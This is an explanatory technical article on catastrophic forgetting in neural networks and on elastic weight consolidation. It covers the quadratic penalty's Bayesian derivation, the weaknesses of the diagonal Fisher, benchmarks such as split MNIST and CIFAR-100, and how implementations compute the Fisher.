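# Weight penalties against forgetting, and why they fail to protect old classes as tasks accumulate

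## Forgetting, task sequences and how they are tested

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's abrupt loss of earlier abilities when it trains on new data without the old. A network that tells handwritten zeros from ones almost perfectly may fail on both after brief training on twos and threes. The problem belongs to continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies models learning from a stream of changing data. One family of remedies keeps no old data and instead penalises changes to the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best known of these methods. How much such a penalty can help depends on what causes the forgetting and how researchers test for it.

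McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that a neural network can lose an old task when it learns a new one. They trained a small network on the addition facts that involve one, then on those that involve two. After a single round on the second set, it could no longer answer the first. Even its performance on 1 + 2, which appeared in both sets, suffered. They called the forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less. Hinton and colleagues had speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes from a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). Ratcliff reported losses similar to McCloskey and Cohen's in 1990 and found that a bigger network did not help.

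### Why the second task overwrites the first

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The letter θ stands for all the weights and θᵢ for a single one. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope and repeats this many thousands of times.

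A model with two weights can show forgetting. Let its output be θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and its loss half the squared error, with both weights starting at 0. Task 1 has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. The gradient is the error times the input, so both weights increase at the same rate until θ = (1, 1), where the output is 2. Task 2 also has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 0. The model initially outputs 1 for this input. Because x₂ = 0, only θ₁ changes, and training ends at θ = (0, 1). The model now fits task 2 exactly, but it outputs 1 instead of 2 for task 1's input. Task 2's loss has no term for the old example, so nothing kept θ₁ from decreasing.

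The model can fit both tasks, since θ = (0, 2) answers both examples correctly. Training on the two examples in alternation converges to this solution. From (0, 1), fitting each in turn takes θ₂ to 1.5, then 1.75, and on towards 2. Van de Ven and colleagues stress that real networks that forget under sequential training can also learn both tasks from mixed data, so a lack of capacity is not the cause. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), which introduced EWC, explains that weights that matter for the old task change to suit the new one. In its digit experiments, performance on the first task fell further the longer plain gradient descent ran on the second, and fell again with each later task.

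### Scores, softmax and output heads

Most of the experiments in this field concern classifiers. The last layer of a classifier, its output head, turns the network's internal description of an image into one score per class, z₁, z₂ and so on. The softmax function converts those scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class, so the loss is near zero when p is near 1. The softmax denominator sums over all the classes included, so a class's probability can fall when another class's score rises, even if its own score doesn't change.

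A task sequence consists of T tasks, numbered t = 1 to T. Each task is a block of training data that is available only while the network trains on it.

### One set of digits, three different tests

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. To make split MNIST, researchers cut it into five tasks of two digits each: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. A network can train on that sequence and then face quite different questions. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, sorted the possibilities into three conditions. For an image of a 1, they come to this:

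| Condition | Does the tester name the task? | What the network must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | Is this a 0 or a 1? |
| Domain-incremental | No | Is this digit even or odd? |
| Class-incremental | No | Which of the ten digits is this? |

In the domain-incremental version, the labels stay the same throughout ("even", "odd") while the images behind them change, as when a driving system encounters new weather. In the class-incremental version, a system might learn cats and dogs first, cows and horses later, and then have to tell a cat from a cow without ever having trained on the two together.

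Telling the network which task an image comes from can change its answer even when its scores stay the same. Suppose that after all five tasks, an image of a 1 gets a score of 1 for digit 0, 4 for digit 1 and 6 for digit 9, with the rest far lower. If the tester names the task, the softmax includes only digits 0 and 1, and the correct answer gets 95%. If it includes all ten digits, the correct answer gets 12% and 9 gets 88%.

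Naming the task also allows a separate head, or even a separate network, for each task. Forgetting cannot occur with separate networks, so they are a fair baseline for task-incremental methods. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs, van de Ven and colleagues divided one network's weight budget among ten small networks and reached 76.8% accuracy, better than several methods designed to prevent forgetting.

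*Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) notes that researchers have run split MNIST as both a task-incremental test, sometimes called "multi-headed", and a class-incremental test, sometimes called "single-headed". Weight penalties do far better in the task-incremental test, where the model is told which task each image comes from, so the same method can appear to succeed or fail on the same digits. Readers of older papers therefore have to check which test was used.

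### Measuring what survives

Let aₖ,ⱼ be the accuracy on task j after training on task k. The accuracy at stage k is the average of aₖ,ⱼ over the k tasks seen so far, and the final accuracy is its value after the last task, T. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines average incremental accuracy as the mean of the stage accuracies from k = 1 to k = T.

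A real run makes the difference plain. In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning* (2026), ResNet-18, a widely used image network, learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in five tasks, with some old images mixed into later training. It had to choose among all classes seen so far, with no task named. Its accuracies, in per cent, were:

| After task | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean |
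|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0 | | | | | 94.0 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 95.2 | | | | 91.8 |
| 3 | 82.3 | 84.4 | 94.6 | | | 87.1 |
| 4 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 75.6 | 93.8 | | 81.8 |
| 5 | 69.3 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 93.4 | 77.9 |

The final accuracy is 77.9%. The average incremental accuracy, which is the mean of the last column, is 86.5%. It is almost nine points higher because it includes the early stages, when the network had few classes to confuse. Some papers emphasize the final accuracy and others the average. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) reports both, and the final accuracy is the stricter measure.

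Neither average shows where the errors fall. As the 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues points out, a network with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with 100% and 0%. The first has no stability, meaning that it keeps nothing of old tasks, and the second has no plasticity, meaning that it cannot learn new ones. Backward transfer, a common measure of stability, is the average change in accuracy on old tasks from just after the network learned each one to the end of the sequence. For the run above it is −20.3 points. The forgetting measure is similar but compares each task's final accuracy with the best accuracy it ever had. Plasticity shows in the accuracy on each task immediately after training on it. Here that stays between 93% and 95% throughout, so the network's losses were all on old tasks. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) introduced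 a score for failure to learn new tasks, called intransigence. It measures how far accuracy on a new task falls short of that of a reference network trained on all the data together.

These stability scores can mislead in class-incremental tests, because choosing among more classes is harder even for a network that has forgotten nothing. Accuracy on task 1 was 94.0% when the network chose between two classes and 69.3% when it chose among ten. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) therefore uses average accuracy as its main measure, to avoid counting the effect of added classes as forgetting.

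### The two reference points

A score means little without knowing what the same network would do with no protection and with no obstacle. Fine-tuning supplies the lower reference: train on the tasks in order and do nothing to preserve the old ones. Joint training supplies the upper one: train on the data of all tasks at once. van de Ven and colleagues measured both, and their final accuracies were:

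| Sequence and condition | Fine-tuning | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, task-incremental | 84.3 | 99.7 |
| Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 60.1 | 98.6 |
| Split MNIST, class-incremental | 19.9 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, task-incremental | 61.4 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, domain-incremental | 18.4 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, class-incremental | 7.7 | 49.8 |

The 19.9% is close to the 20% that a network would score on split MNIST by getting the last two digits right and every other digit wrong. A class-incremental result near 20% therefore means that the network has retained almost nothing but the final task. With ten tasks, the equivalent score is at most 10%.

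Joint training is a reference rather than a strict upper limit, since one replay method in the same comparison reached 79.1% on task-incremental CIFAR-100, slightly above the joint figure. The joint figure also depends on the network and the training recipe. *REDAR* (2026) reports 72.9% for joint training on CIFAR-100, compared with the 49.8% given above. A class-incremental score of 45% would therefore be close to the joint figure in one setting and far below it in the other.

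### Working without the old data

A data-free method keeps no examples from earlier tasks and generates none, so it cannot prevent forgetting by training on old and new data together. Some papers use the term more loosely. *Always Be Dreaming* (2021) applies it to methods that train on synthetic images generated from the old network, and many papers use "exemplar-free" to mean only that no real examples are kept.

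People most often cite privacy as the reason for not keeping old training data. *LibContinual* (2025) points to regulations that often forbid long-term storage of user-submitted data, and *Always Be Dreaming* mentions vision systems that learn from data nobody may legally store. A licence that expires after training would create the same obstacle. The other usual reason is to save memory, which is a weak reason on the standard benchmarks. A hundred CIFAR-100 images per class take up about 31 megabytes uncompressed, while a weight penalty that stores two extra numbers for each of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights needs about 90 megabytes. Saving memory becomes a stronger reason with large images, long sequences or small networks.

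Replay, the main alternative, mixes stored or generated old examples into the training on each new task, so the loss again has a term for the old data. It works less well when fewer examples are stored. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026), retention of an earlier question-answering task declined steadily as the number of saved examples fell from 418 to four. Network growth, the other main approach, adds new weights for each task and leaves the old ones alone, but the model gets larger as tasks accumulate, as McCaffary (2021) observes in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*.

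### The benchmarks

Four task sequences account for most of the published evidence on weight penalties:

- Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task but shuffles the pixels of every image by a fixed random rule, with a new rule for each task. Each task is as hard as the original for a network that treats pixels as an unordered list, and each needs a different solution. It is usually a domain-incremental test, and many researchers now consider it too artificial.
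- Split MNIST is the sequence of five digit pairs, and researchers have run it under all three conditions.
- CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 32 × 32 colour photographs, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. Liu and Chang cut it into 5, 10 or 20 equal tasks, which means 20, 10 or 5 new classes at a time. They also run a "big-start" version in which the first task holds 40 or 50 classes, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.
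- ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 artistic renditions, such as cartoons and origami, of 200 classes from the ImageNet photo collection. *DualPrompt* (2022) cut it into ten tasks of 20 classes for networks that arrive already trained. Such networks have usually seen ImageNet's photographs during that earlier training, so a sequence of ordinary ImageNet classes would test them on familiar material.

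## The quadratic penalty and the Bayesian argument for it

In the two-weight example above, fitting task 2 moved θ₁ from 1 to 0 because task 2's loss had no term for the old example. Elastic weight consolidation adds a quadratic penalty on the weights that stands in for the old loss, so the old example doesn't have to be stored. The penalty is lowest at the values the weights had when the old task ended. Kirkpatrick and colleagues justified it with a Bayesian argument, and each step of that argument assumes something about the network that may not be true.

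### Bayes' rule, one task at a time

Call the two tasks A and B, with training data D_A and D_B. The Bayesian approach assigns a probability to every possible setting θ of the weights. It starts from a prior, p(θ), which holds before any data arrive. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, p(D | θ), which is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the observed labels. After rescaling, the product is the posterior, p(θ | D). Applying the rule to one block of data after another gives the same answer as applying it to everything at once, so the posterior after task A can serve as the prior for task B:

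$$p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \frac{p(D_B \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D_A)}{p(D_B \mid D_A)}$$

Training minimises a loss, so it helps to take logarithms and flip the sign. The term −log p(D_B | θ) is then the usual classification loss, summed over task B's examples. Writing it as L_B(θ) gives

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = L_B(\theta) - \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}$$

The constant does not depend on the weights, so it has no effect on training. (The 2016 paper has p(D_B) in the denominator where p(D_B | D_A) belongs, a harmless slip. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) corrects it.) The middle term contains everything that task A contributes. If we could store this term exactly, we could discard D_A and still find the weights that joint training would find. But it is a function of millions of variables with no compact formula, and evaluating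 it at a new θ requires going through D_A again.

### From the posterior to the penalty

The Laplace approximation replaces a probability distribution over weights with a Gaussian centred on its peak. David MacKay pioneered its use for neural networks in 1992. Let θ* be the weights at the end of task A, which will be the anchor. Near θ*, a Taylor expansion writes −log p(θ | D_A) as its value at θ*, plus a slope term, plus a curvature term. If θ* is a minimum, the slope is zero and only the curvature remains:

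$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*) + \text{constant}$$

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. It is also the Gaussian's precision, the inverse of its variance, so a large diagonal entry means that the old data constrain that weight tightly. According to the tutorial *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)* (2021), the Gaussian approximation assumes a smooth posterior with one dominant peak.

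For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries and takes about four terabytes to store. EWC avoids this with two simplifications. It replaces H with the Fisher information, the expected squared gradient of the log-probability, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. (Many implementations use the training labels instead, which gives a different quantity, the empirical Fisher.) It then keeps only the diagonal, one number Fᵢ per weight. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) therefore classes EWC as diagonal Laplace propagation, and gives the resources needed for the full Hessian as the motive. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose the Fisher because it equals the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, needs only first derivatives, and never gives a negative curvature.

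In a model with one weight, the Fisher information matches the curvature of the loss. Suppose task A has ten copies of the same input, nine labelled "yes" and one "no", and the model answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Training ends at p = 0.9, where θ is about 2.2. The slope of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.1 for a "yes" and −p = −0.9 for a "no". If labels are drawn from the model, the average squared slope, which is the Fisher information, is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The second derivative of the average loss, p(1 − p), is also 0.09.

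With both simplifications in place, the training loss for task B becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

Huszár's derivation also includes a small term from the prior, which EWC drops, and has the number of examples in task A in place of λ. Bayes' rule therefore fixes λ. If L_B and Fᵢ are both sums over the data, λ is 1. If both are averages, λ is the size of task A divided by the size of task B.

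Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the penalty to a set of springs, each tying one weight to its old value with its own stiffness. Suppose training on task B alone would move a weight from 1 to 0, and task B's loss has curvature 1 in that weight. With λ = 1, the weight ends at 0.9 if its importance is 9 and at 0.1 if its importance is 1/9.

### What the argument assumes

The derivation holds only if training on task A ended at a minimum, because otherwise the slope term does not vanish. Suppose A's loss is ½θ² and training stops early at θ = 1. If task B then moves the weight to 2, A's loss rises by 1.5 but the penalty is only 0.5. Moving the weight to 0 instead incurs the same penalty, even though A's loss falls. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *How Do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, consider a zero gradient on past tasks unlikely in practice.

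The old loss must also keep its bowl shape as far as the weights will move, and in the yes/no model it does not. Suppose task B has ten copies of the same input with the proportions reversed, nine "no" and one "yes". Training on all twenty examples would give p = 0.5, but training on task B with the penalty at λ = 1 gives p = 0.35, which leans towards the new task. A's real loss climbs more steeply than the bowl on that side. Moving from p = 0.9 to p = 0.1 raises A's average loss by 1.76, while the quadratic rises by only 0.87. In this example, a λ of about 2 happens to restore p = 0.5.

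It is unclear how much the shape of the quadratic penalty matters in real networks. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, used the old data after each task to recompute every earlier curvature at the newest weights. Average accuracy over five image datasets was 82.6%, against 82.7% with the stored values, so stale curvature did not reduce accuracy there. de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, suspect that it can do harm. They compared EWC, using a stored full Fisher, with their own method, which re-estimates the interactions between weights during training. Task A's loss rose about equally under both, but its accuracy fell further under EWC.

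The quadratic penalty works only if a good solution for task B lies near the one found for task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued that this is likely in a large network, because many different weight settings perform equally well. If there is no such solution nearby, no penalty strength can help. For example, a single weight that has to be 1 for task A and −1 for task B will end up somewhere between the two, and λ only determines which task it fits worse.

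Finally, λ should in theory be close to 1, but researchers tune it over a very wide range. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 in their video game experiments. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that the best value can shift by orders of magnitude depending on how the code computes the Fisher. Ritter and colleagues take a λ far from 1 as a sign that the Gaussian fits the real posterior poorly. They chose λ by validation error across all tasks at the end of the sequence, which requires data from earlier tasks that a strictly data-free learner would not have.

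A large λ can break training. With learning rate η, the penalty moves each weight a fraction ηλFᵢ of the way back to its anchor at every gradient step. If this fraction exceeds 1, the weight overshoots the anchor, and if it exceeds 2, each overshoot is bigger than the last. Lubana and colleagues trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million weights, and EWC became unstable when the fraction exceeded 1 for only five of them. The most important weight therefore limits λ for all the others. If the largest importance is 10 and the learning rate is 0.001, λ cannot exceed 100 without that weight overshooting, and a weight of importance 0.01 then moves back by at most 0.1% of its displacement per step.

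### Treating weights one at a time

Keeping only the diagonal assumes that the effect of changing one weight on the old loss does not depend on changes to the others. This assumption fails even with two weights, for example when the old loss is ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)². Suppose training on task A ended at (½, ½). The loss depends only on the sum of the weights. All four entries of its Hessian are 1, and the diagonal keeps two of them.

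| Change in (θ₁, θ₂) | Real rise in A's loss | Penalty from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, +0.1) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| (+0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.01 |

The true curvature is 2 along the direction (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), but the diagonal approximation gives 1 along both. The penalty is therefore half as strong as it should be along (1, 1), where task A is sensitive, and it restricts movement along (1, −1), where the weights could move freely.

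A new task B needs θ₁ = 0 and has loss ½θ₁². The point (0, 1) solves both tasks and lies along the free direction from (½, ½). A penalty with the full Hessian gives this solution for any positive λ, but the diagonal penalty never does. Task B's loss does not involve θ₂, so under the diagonal penalty θ₂ stays at ½ and θ₁ settles at λ/(2 + 2λ). With λ = 1, θ₁ is 0.25 and each task has an error of 0.25. With λ = 3, the error is 0.125 on task A and 0.375 on task B. The two errors add up to ½ for every λ, so tuning λ only shifts error from one task to the other.

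The mismatch gets worse with more weights. For the loss ½(θ₁ + … + θ_d − 1)², the true curvature is d along (1, …, 1) and 0 in the other d − 1 directions, while the diagonal approximation gives 1 in every direction. With 100 weights, the penalty is 100 times too weak along the only direction that affects task A. Raising λ to 100 would fully protect that direction, but it would also put a curvature of 100 on the 99 directions where changes don't affect task A.

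Real networks look more like the hundred-weight case than the two-weight one. De Haan and colleagues computed the full Fisher for a small digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 units and measured its overlap with the diagonal, where 1 means that the two matrices match up to a constant factor. The overlap was about 0.09, compared with about 0.01 for a uniform penalty, which gives every weight the same importance. In the example with d weights the overlap is 1/√d, so about 120 completely entangled weights would give 0.09. Heckel (2021) proved in *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations* that EWC can forget catastrophically under otherwise ideal conditions if the diagonal approximates the old Hessian poorly. Heckel's remedy stores a compressed record of how the outputs on old data respond to each weight. It provably prevents forgetting in linear models and very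 wide networks but uses more memory.

### The 2016 experiments

The first results were surprisingly good given these weaknesses. Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested permuted MNIST, using a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 400 units and 20 passes through the data per task. They trained on three pixel shufflings in sequence and compared plain gradient descent, a uniform penalty and EWC. The uniform penalty preserved much more of the network's performance on task A than plain training did, but the network could not learn task B properly because the penalty restricted every weight equally. EWC learned the new tasks and kept the old ones.

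They also ran longer sequences and compared EWC with plain training plus dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Earlier work had used dropout to reach reasonable results on no more than two shufflings. EWC's error grew only modestly as tasks accumulated. To give the dropout network its best chance, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and stopped training when the error across all shufflings seen so far began to rise. That stopping rule uses validation data from old tasks, so this part of the experiment was not strictly data-free.

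Kirkpatrick et al. measured how much the Fisher values of two tasks overlapped across the weights of a network with six hidden layers. When the tasks differed only in a shuffled 8 × 8 patch at the centre of the image, the overlap was high in every layer. Shuffling a 26 × 26 patch, almost the whole image, left little overlap in the early layers, but the layers near the output were still used for both tasks. This is some evidence that, on this benchmark, a solution for the second task lies near the solution for the first.

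In the more ambitious test, one agent trained on ten Atari games in random order, with returns to games it had already played. The researchers drew the ten from 19 games that the same kind of agent could learn to play at human level when trained on one game alone. A game scored 0 for random play and 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. The researchers averaged totals over ten sets of games, with four runs each. The agent trained without protection never learned to play more than one game, and its total stayed below 1. The agent with EWC learned several games, though its total was lower than that of ten agents each trained on a single game.

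The agent relied on more than the penalty to do this. It had a module that modelled the pixels on the screen to recognise which game it was playing, and it added a new model when none of the existing ones fitted. Each layer had a separate bias and multiplier per unit for each game, which other games could not overwrite. The agent also trained from a separate replay buffer of stored experience for each game it had recognised, so it was not data-free. Although it received no task label, its test was therefore closer to a task-incremental one than the lack of a label suggests. Supplying the true name of the game improved the score only modestly, which suggests that the recognition module already worked well.

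Kirkpatrick and colleagues then checked the importance values. They trained an agent on a single game and added random noise to its weights at every time step, over ten full episodes. Noise that was smaller on weights with high Fisher values did less damage than uniform noise, so the diagonal does carry information about importance. They also added noise only to weights whose Fisher value was zero, which should have had no effect, but it did as much damage as the noise shaped by the Fisher. They concluded that the method treated certain weights as unimportant with too much confidence. The Fisher describes the effect of an infinitesimally small change at one point, so a weight with a Fisher value of zero can still matter when it moves a finite distance.

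In a student replication with the same title as the original, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of 400 units on permuted MNIST and on a version that rotates the digits. EWC forgot less than plain training or a uniform penalty, but accuracy fell short of the 2016 figures. Over ten permutations, EWC was clearly better only on the first task. The best λ in cross-validation was 1,000, but the final runs used 10,000 or 20,000, and higher values sometimes made the loss diverge. The original stopping rule ended training on most tasks after about two passes through the data, because forgetting of old tasks triggered it. Loke, Quadri and colleagues suggest the gap in accuracy may come from differences in tuning, architecture or computing budget, or possibly from undisclosed training tricks.

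The 2016 result against the uniform penalty has not carried over to every benchmark. Lubana and colleagues compared EWC with the uniform penalty on CIFAR-100, with ten classes per task and the task identity given. They set λ on the first three tasks and evaluated on the other seven. After 30 passes per task, plain training reached 60.7% average accuracy, EWC 63.6% and the uniform penalty 66.2%. Average forgetting was 4.6 points with EWC and 0.3 with the uniform penalty. They attribute this to the Fisher assigning much lower importance to the deeper layers, where most forgetting occurs. When they rescaled EWC so that every layer had the same average importance, it reached 66.8%. The tasks may explain the difference from 2016. Every new pixel shuffling needs new weights in the first layer, so a penalty that holds all weights equally does a lot of harm. Photograph tasks can share their early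 layers, so those layers need to change less.

### Keeping the interactions between weights

Ritter and colleagues kept some of the interactions between weights that the diagonal approximation discards. For two weights in the same layer and a single training example, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the pair is the product of the weights' inputs times the second derivative of the loss with respect to the two units they feed. The layer's block of the Hessian therefore factors into a table for its inputs and a table for its outputs, a structure called a Kronecker product. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so its full block has 100 million entries, but the two tables together have only 20,000. In the two-weight example, this factorization gives the exact Hessian.

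The method still makes two approximations. It averages each table separately over the dataset and multiplies the averages, which is exact only if the two tables are independent. It also ignores interactions between layers.

On permuted MNIST the gain was large. Ritter and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, on 50 shufflings in a row. The Kronecker version kept average accuracy above 90%, nearly as high as a network trained jointly on all the data. With λ = 1 it learned new tasks well but slowly lost the first one. With λ = 100 it remembered the first task perfectly but could not learn new ones well. At λ = 3 it did about equally well on the oldest and newest tasks. They found no λ that achieved this balance with the diagonal version. As in the two-weight example, changing λ only moved the error between tasks. The best λ for the Kronecker version was above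 1, which suggests that even this version constrained the weights too loosely.

They then trained a small convolutional network on five image datasets in turn, with a separate output layer for each. The table gives accuracy on each dataset after the last one, in per cent:

| Dataset, in training order | EWC (diagonal) | Same penalty, Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.8 | 97.9 |
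| notMNIST (letters) | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| SVHN (street numbers) | 79.8 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Average | 83.0 | 85.3 |

Almost all of the improvement is on the last two datasets. The diagonal penalty already protected the first three, and the richer one gave the network more room to learn the later ones. This fits the two-weight example, in which the diagonal penalty resists harmless changes to the weights. The gain was small on a different test, where the network learned the digits 0 to 4, then 5 to 9, and had to choose among all ten. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) has since applied the Laplace approach to fine-tuning methods that train only a small share of a model's weights.

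An approximation that needs even fewer resources suits models whose curvature is concentrated in a single direction. This appears to be true of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, computed the full empirical Fisher for a diffusion model small enough to allow it. At high noise levels, one direction accounted for about 99% of the curvature. The diagonal had a relative error close to 1.0 at every noise level, the same as a matrix of zeros. They therefore stored the average gradient μ and a scale c, and penalised c(μᵀ(θ − θ*))², which needs no more resources than the diagonal. The d-weight example has exactly this form, with μ pointing along (1, …, 1).

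They tested this on image generation with new classes in each task, using five tasks for CIFAR-10 and twenty for a shrunken version of ImageNet. They scored the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. For replay, they trained the current model to match the previous model's output on images that the previous model had generated.

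| Method | CIFAR-10, final FID | ImageNet, final FID |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 115.4 | 265.9 |
| Diagonal penalty | 128.6 | 86.1 |
| Rank-1 penalty | 120.0 | 74.3 |
| Replay | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Replay and diagonal penalty | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Replay and rank-1 penalty | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Training on all classes together | 23.3 | 11.7 |

On CIFAR-10, neither penalty alone did better than no protection. The diagonal penalty made replay worse on both datasets, and the rank-1 penalty made it clearly better. Wang, Gupta and colleagues explain this by the distance between solutions. Without replay, the tasks end in separate regions of weight space, and an accurate estimate of the curvature around one region helps little if the other task has no good solution there. Replay moves the model towards a shared region, and the penalty then helps to keep it there. The best result therefore came from combining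 the rank-1 penalty with generated old data. The rank-1 shape also depends on the model. In a variational autoencoder, another kind of image generator, the leading direction accounted for only about half of the curvature.

The digit classifier of de Haan and colleagues was small enough to test the limiting case, a penalty that uses the full Fisher matrix with exact entries. Task A's loss rose least with this penalty, more with the diagonal Fisher, and most with plain training. But under all three, the loss measured over all the classes together fell at first and then rose again, because training on the new classes kept lowering the old classes' scores.

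## Estimating which weights matter

Most EWC code does not compute the Fisher information required by the Bayesian argument, and alternative methods use their own importance measures. The choice of measure determines which old examples the penalty protects, because most measures give a well-learned example much less influence than a poorly learned one.

### Two Fishers

Written out for a weight θᵢ and N old inputs, the exact diagonal Fisher is

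$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{y} p(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

The empirical Fisher keeps only the term for the observed label:

$$\hat F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

A classifier with two classes and one score shows how much the empirical and exact Fisher can differ. By the chain rule, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to a weight is its gradient with respect to the score times the score's gradient with respect to the weight. Only the first factor depends on the label. If the model gives the correct class probability p, that factor is 1 − p for the correct label and −p for the other. The empirical Fisher uses only the correct label, so it contains (1 − p)². The exact Fisher averages over both labels, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it contains p(1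 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

| Probability of the correct class | Squared gradient, observed label | Average over the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

Raising the predicted probability of an example's correct class from 0.6 to 0.99 divides the example's contribution to a weight's importance by 24 under the exact Fisher and by 1,600 under the empirical one. If one weight matters for an example at 0.6 and another matters for an example at 0.99, the empirical Fisher protects the first weight 1,600 times as strongly, although the network could forget either example. Raising λ multiplies both importances by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

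The two quantities agree when the labels are as uncertain as the model's predictions, as in the earlier one-weight example with nine "yes" labels and one "no", where the single "no" contributed 0.081 of the average squared gradient of 0.09. But training images usually have one label each, and a large network learns nearly all of them with high confidence, so few examples produce the large gradients that would keep the average up.

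People still use the empirical Fisher partly because it takes less computation than the exact version, which needs a separate gradient for each class on each example. As van de Ven recounts, *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* justified the empirical Fisher by arguing that a well-trained model's predictions approach the true labels, so the two versions should behave alike. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the conditions for this are unlikely to hold in practice and that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature. In the two-class example, both versions go to zero as p approaches 1, but the empirical one is (1 − p)/p times the exact one, or about 1% of it at p = 0.99.

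The exact Fisher also gives too small a penalty for confident examples. It is the correct curvature at the anchor, but the real loss rises more steeply than the quadratic penalty, as in the earlier yes/no example. A score of 4.6, for instance, gives p = 0.99. If training on a new task pushes this score to 0, the probability falls to 0.5 and the old loss rises by 0.68. With λ = 1, the penalty for that change is 0.10 with the exact Fisher and 0.001 with the empirical Fisher.

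### What the code computes

The original EWC paper did not explain how to compute the Fisher and came with no official code. Van de Ven found several versions in use. The most common is probably a cruder form of the empirical Fisher, which squares the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient separately. Popular libraries such as Avalanche and PyCIL use this version, probably because PyTorch, the standard programming framework, normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch.

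Averaging gradients before squaring them lets them cancel. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1 for some weight, the average of their squares is 1, but the square of their average is 0. If 128 gradients vary independently around zero, the square of their average is typically 128 times smaller than the average of their squares. This would explain why the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact Fisher did.

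On split MNIST with the task named, every version reached about 99% at its best λ. Van de Ven then tried CIFAR-10 in five tasks, again with the task named, and averaged 30 runs:

| How the code computes the Fisher | Final accuracy, % | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all training examples | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6 | 668 |
| One label per example, drawn from the model | 83.8 | 817 |
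| Observed label | 83.3 | 817 |
| Observed label, batches of 128 | 83.4 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5 | 627 |

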